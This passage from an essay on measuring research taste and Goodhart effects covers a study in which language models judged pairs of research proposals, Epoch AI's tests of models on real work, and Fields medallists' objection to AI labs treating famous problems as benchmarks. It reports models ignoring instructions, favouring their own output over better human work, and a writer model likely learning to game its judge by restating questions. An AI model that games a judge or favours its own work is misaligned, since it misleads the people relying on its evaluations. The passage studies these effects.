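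At first, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, researchers outside that person's discussion pair agreed only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues counted only revised judgements that the researcher felt strongly confident about. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77 percent.

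The best language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60 percent of pairs, but in only 48 percent when it did little reasoning. Nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, though with so few pairs each result is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

Some errors had nothing to do with research quality. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points. Models also overweighted how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A writer trained against such a judge would probably learn to restate the question at length.

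A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had tried very hard, since the researchers seemed to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used little text and no web search. More effort might raise both figures. The low initial agreement among experts would still be a problem for anyone training a judge on quick individual ratings, because much of what the judge learned would be noise.

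In a broader comparison at the research group Epoch AI, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave models some of the group's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards the group applies to people. The two leading models averaged 65 percent. A few weeks later, a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for employees.

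The follow-up also found that the models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and preferred their own output to better human work. If a model serves as the learned criterion of interestingness for candidates that it or a closely related model produced, their shared preference pushes the output further toward what they already favour. That preference could explain the high scores without any role for human taste.

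### Famous problems as a target

Something similar to the Goodhart effect may already be happening to mathematics as a whole. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving such problems as a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

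The number of solved problems used to be a good proxy because a mathematician who settled a famous conjecture usually had to develop new ideas, which others could learn and use elsewhere. A machine that finds a proof without passing on such ideas raises the count but leaves out much of what it used to indicate. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, this is closest to a causal effect, like locking visitors in a museum to raise viewing times.

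The case differs from maximizing a formula in several ways. The companies compete for the prestige of solving problems that mathematicians chose one by one over many decades, and no one has written down a score for every possible theorem. Mathematicians wanted correct proofs of famous conjectures, so the results are not degenerate solutions. The people who set the target can still object to how others pursue it, as the medallists did.

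The declaration is expert testimony and doesn't measure how much understanding has suffered. Some of the loss may be temporary. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians then wrote a paper about the disproof, and Gangloff says the counterexample has since been checked and understood. The ideas behind it all turned out to be in the existing literature.
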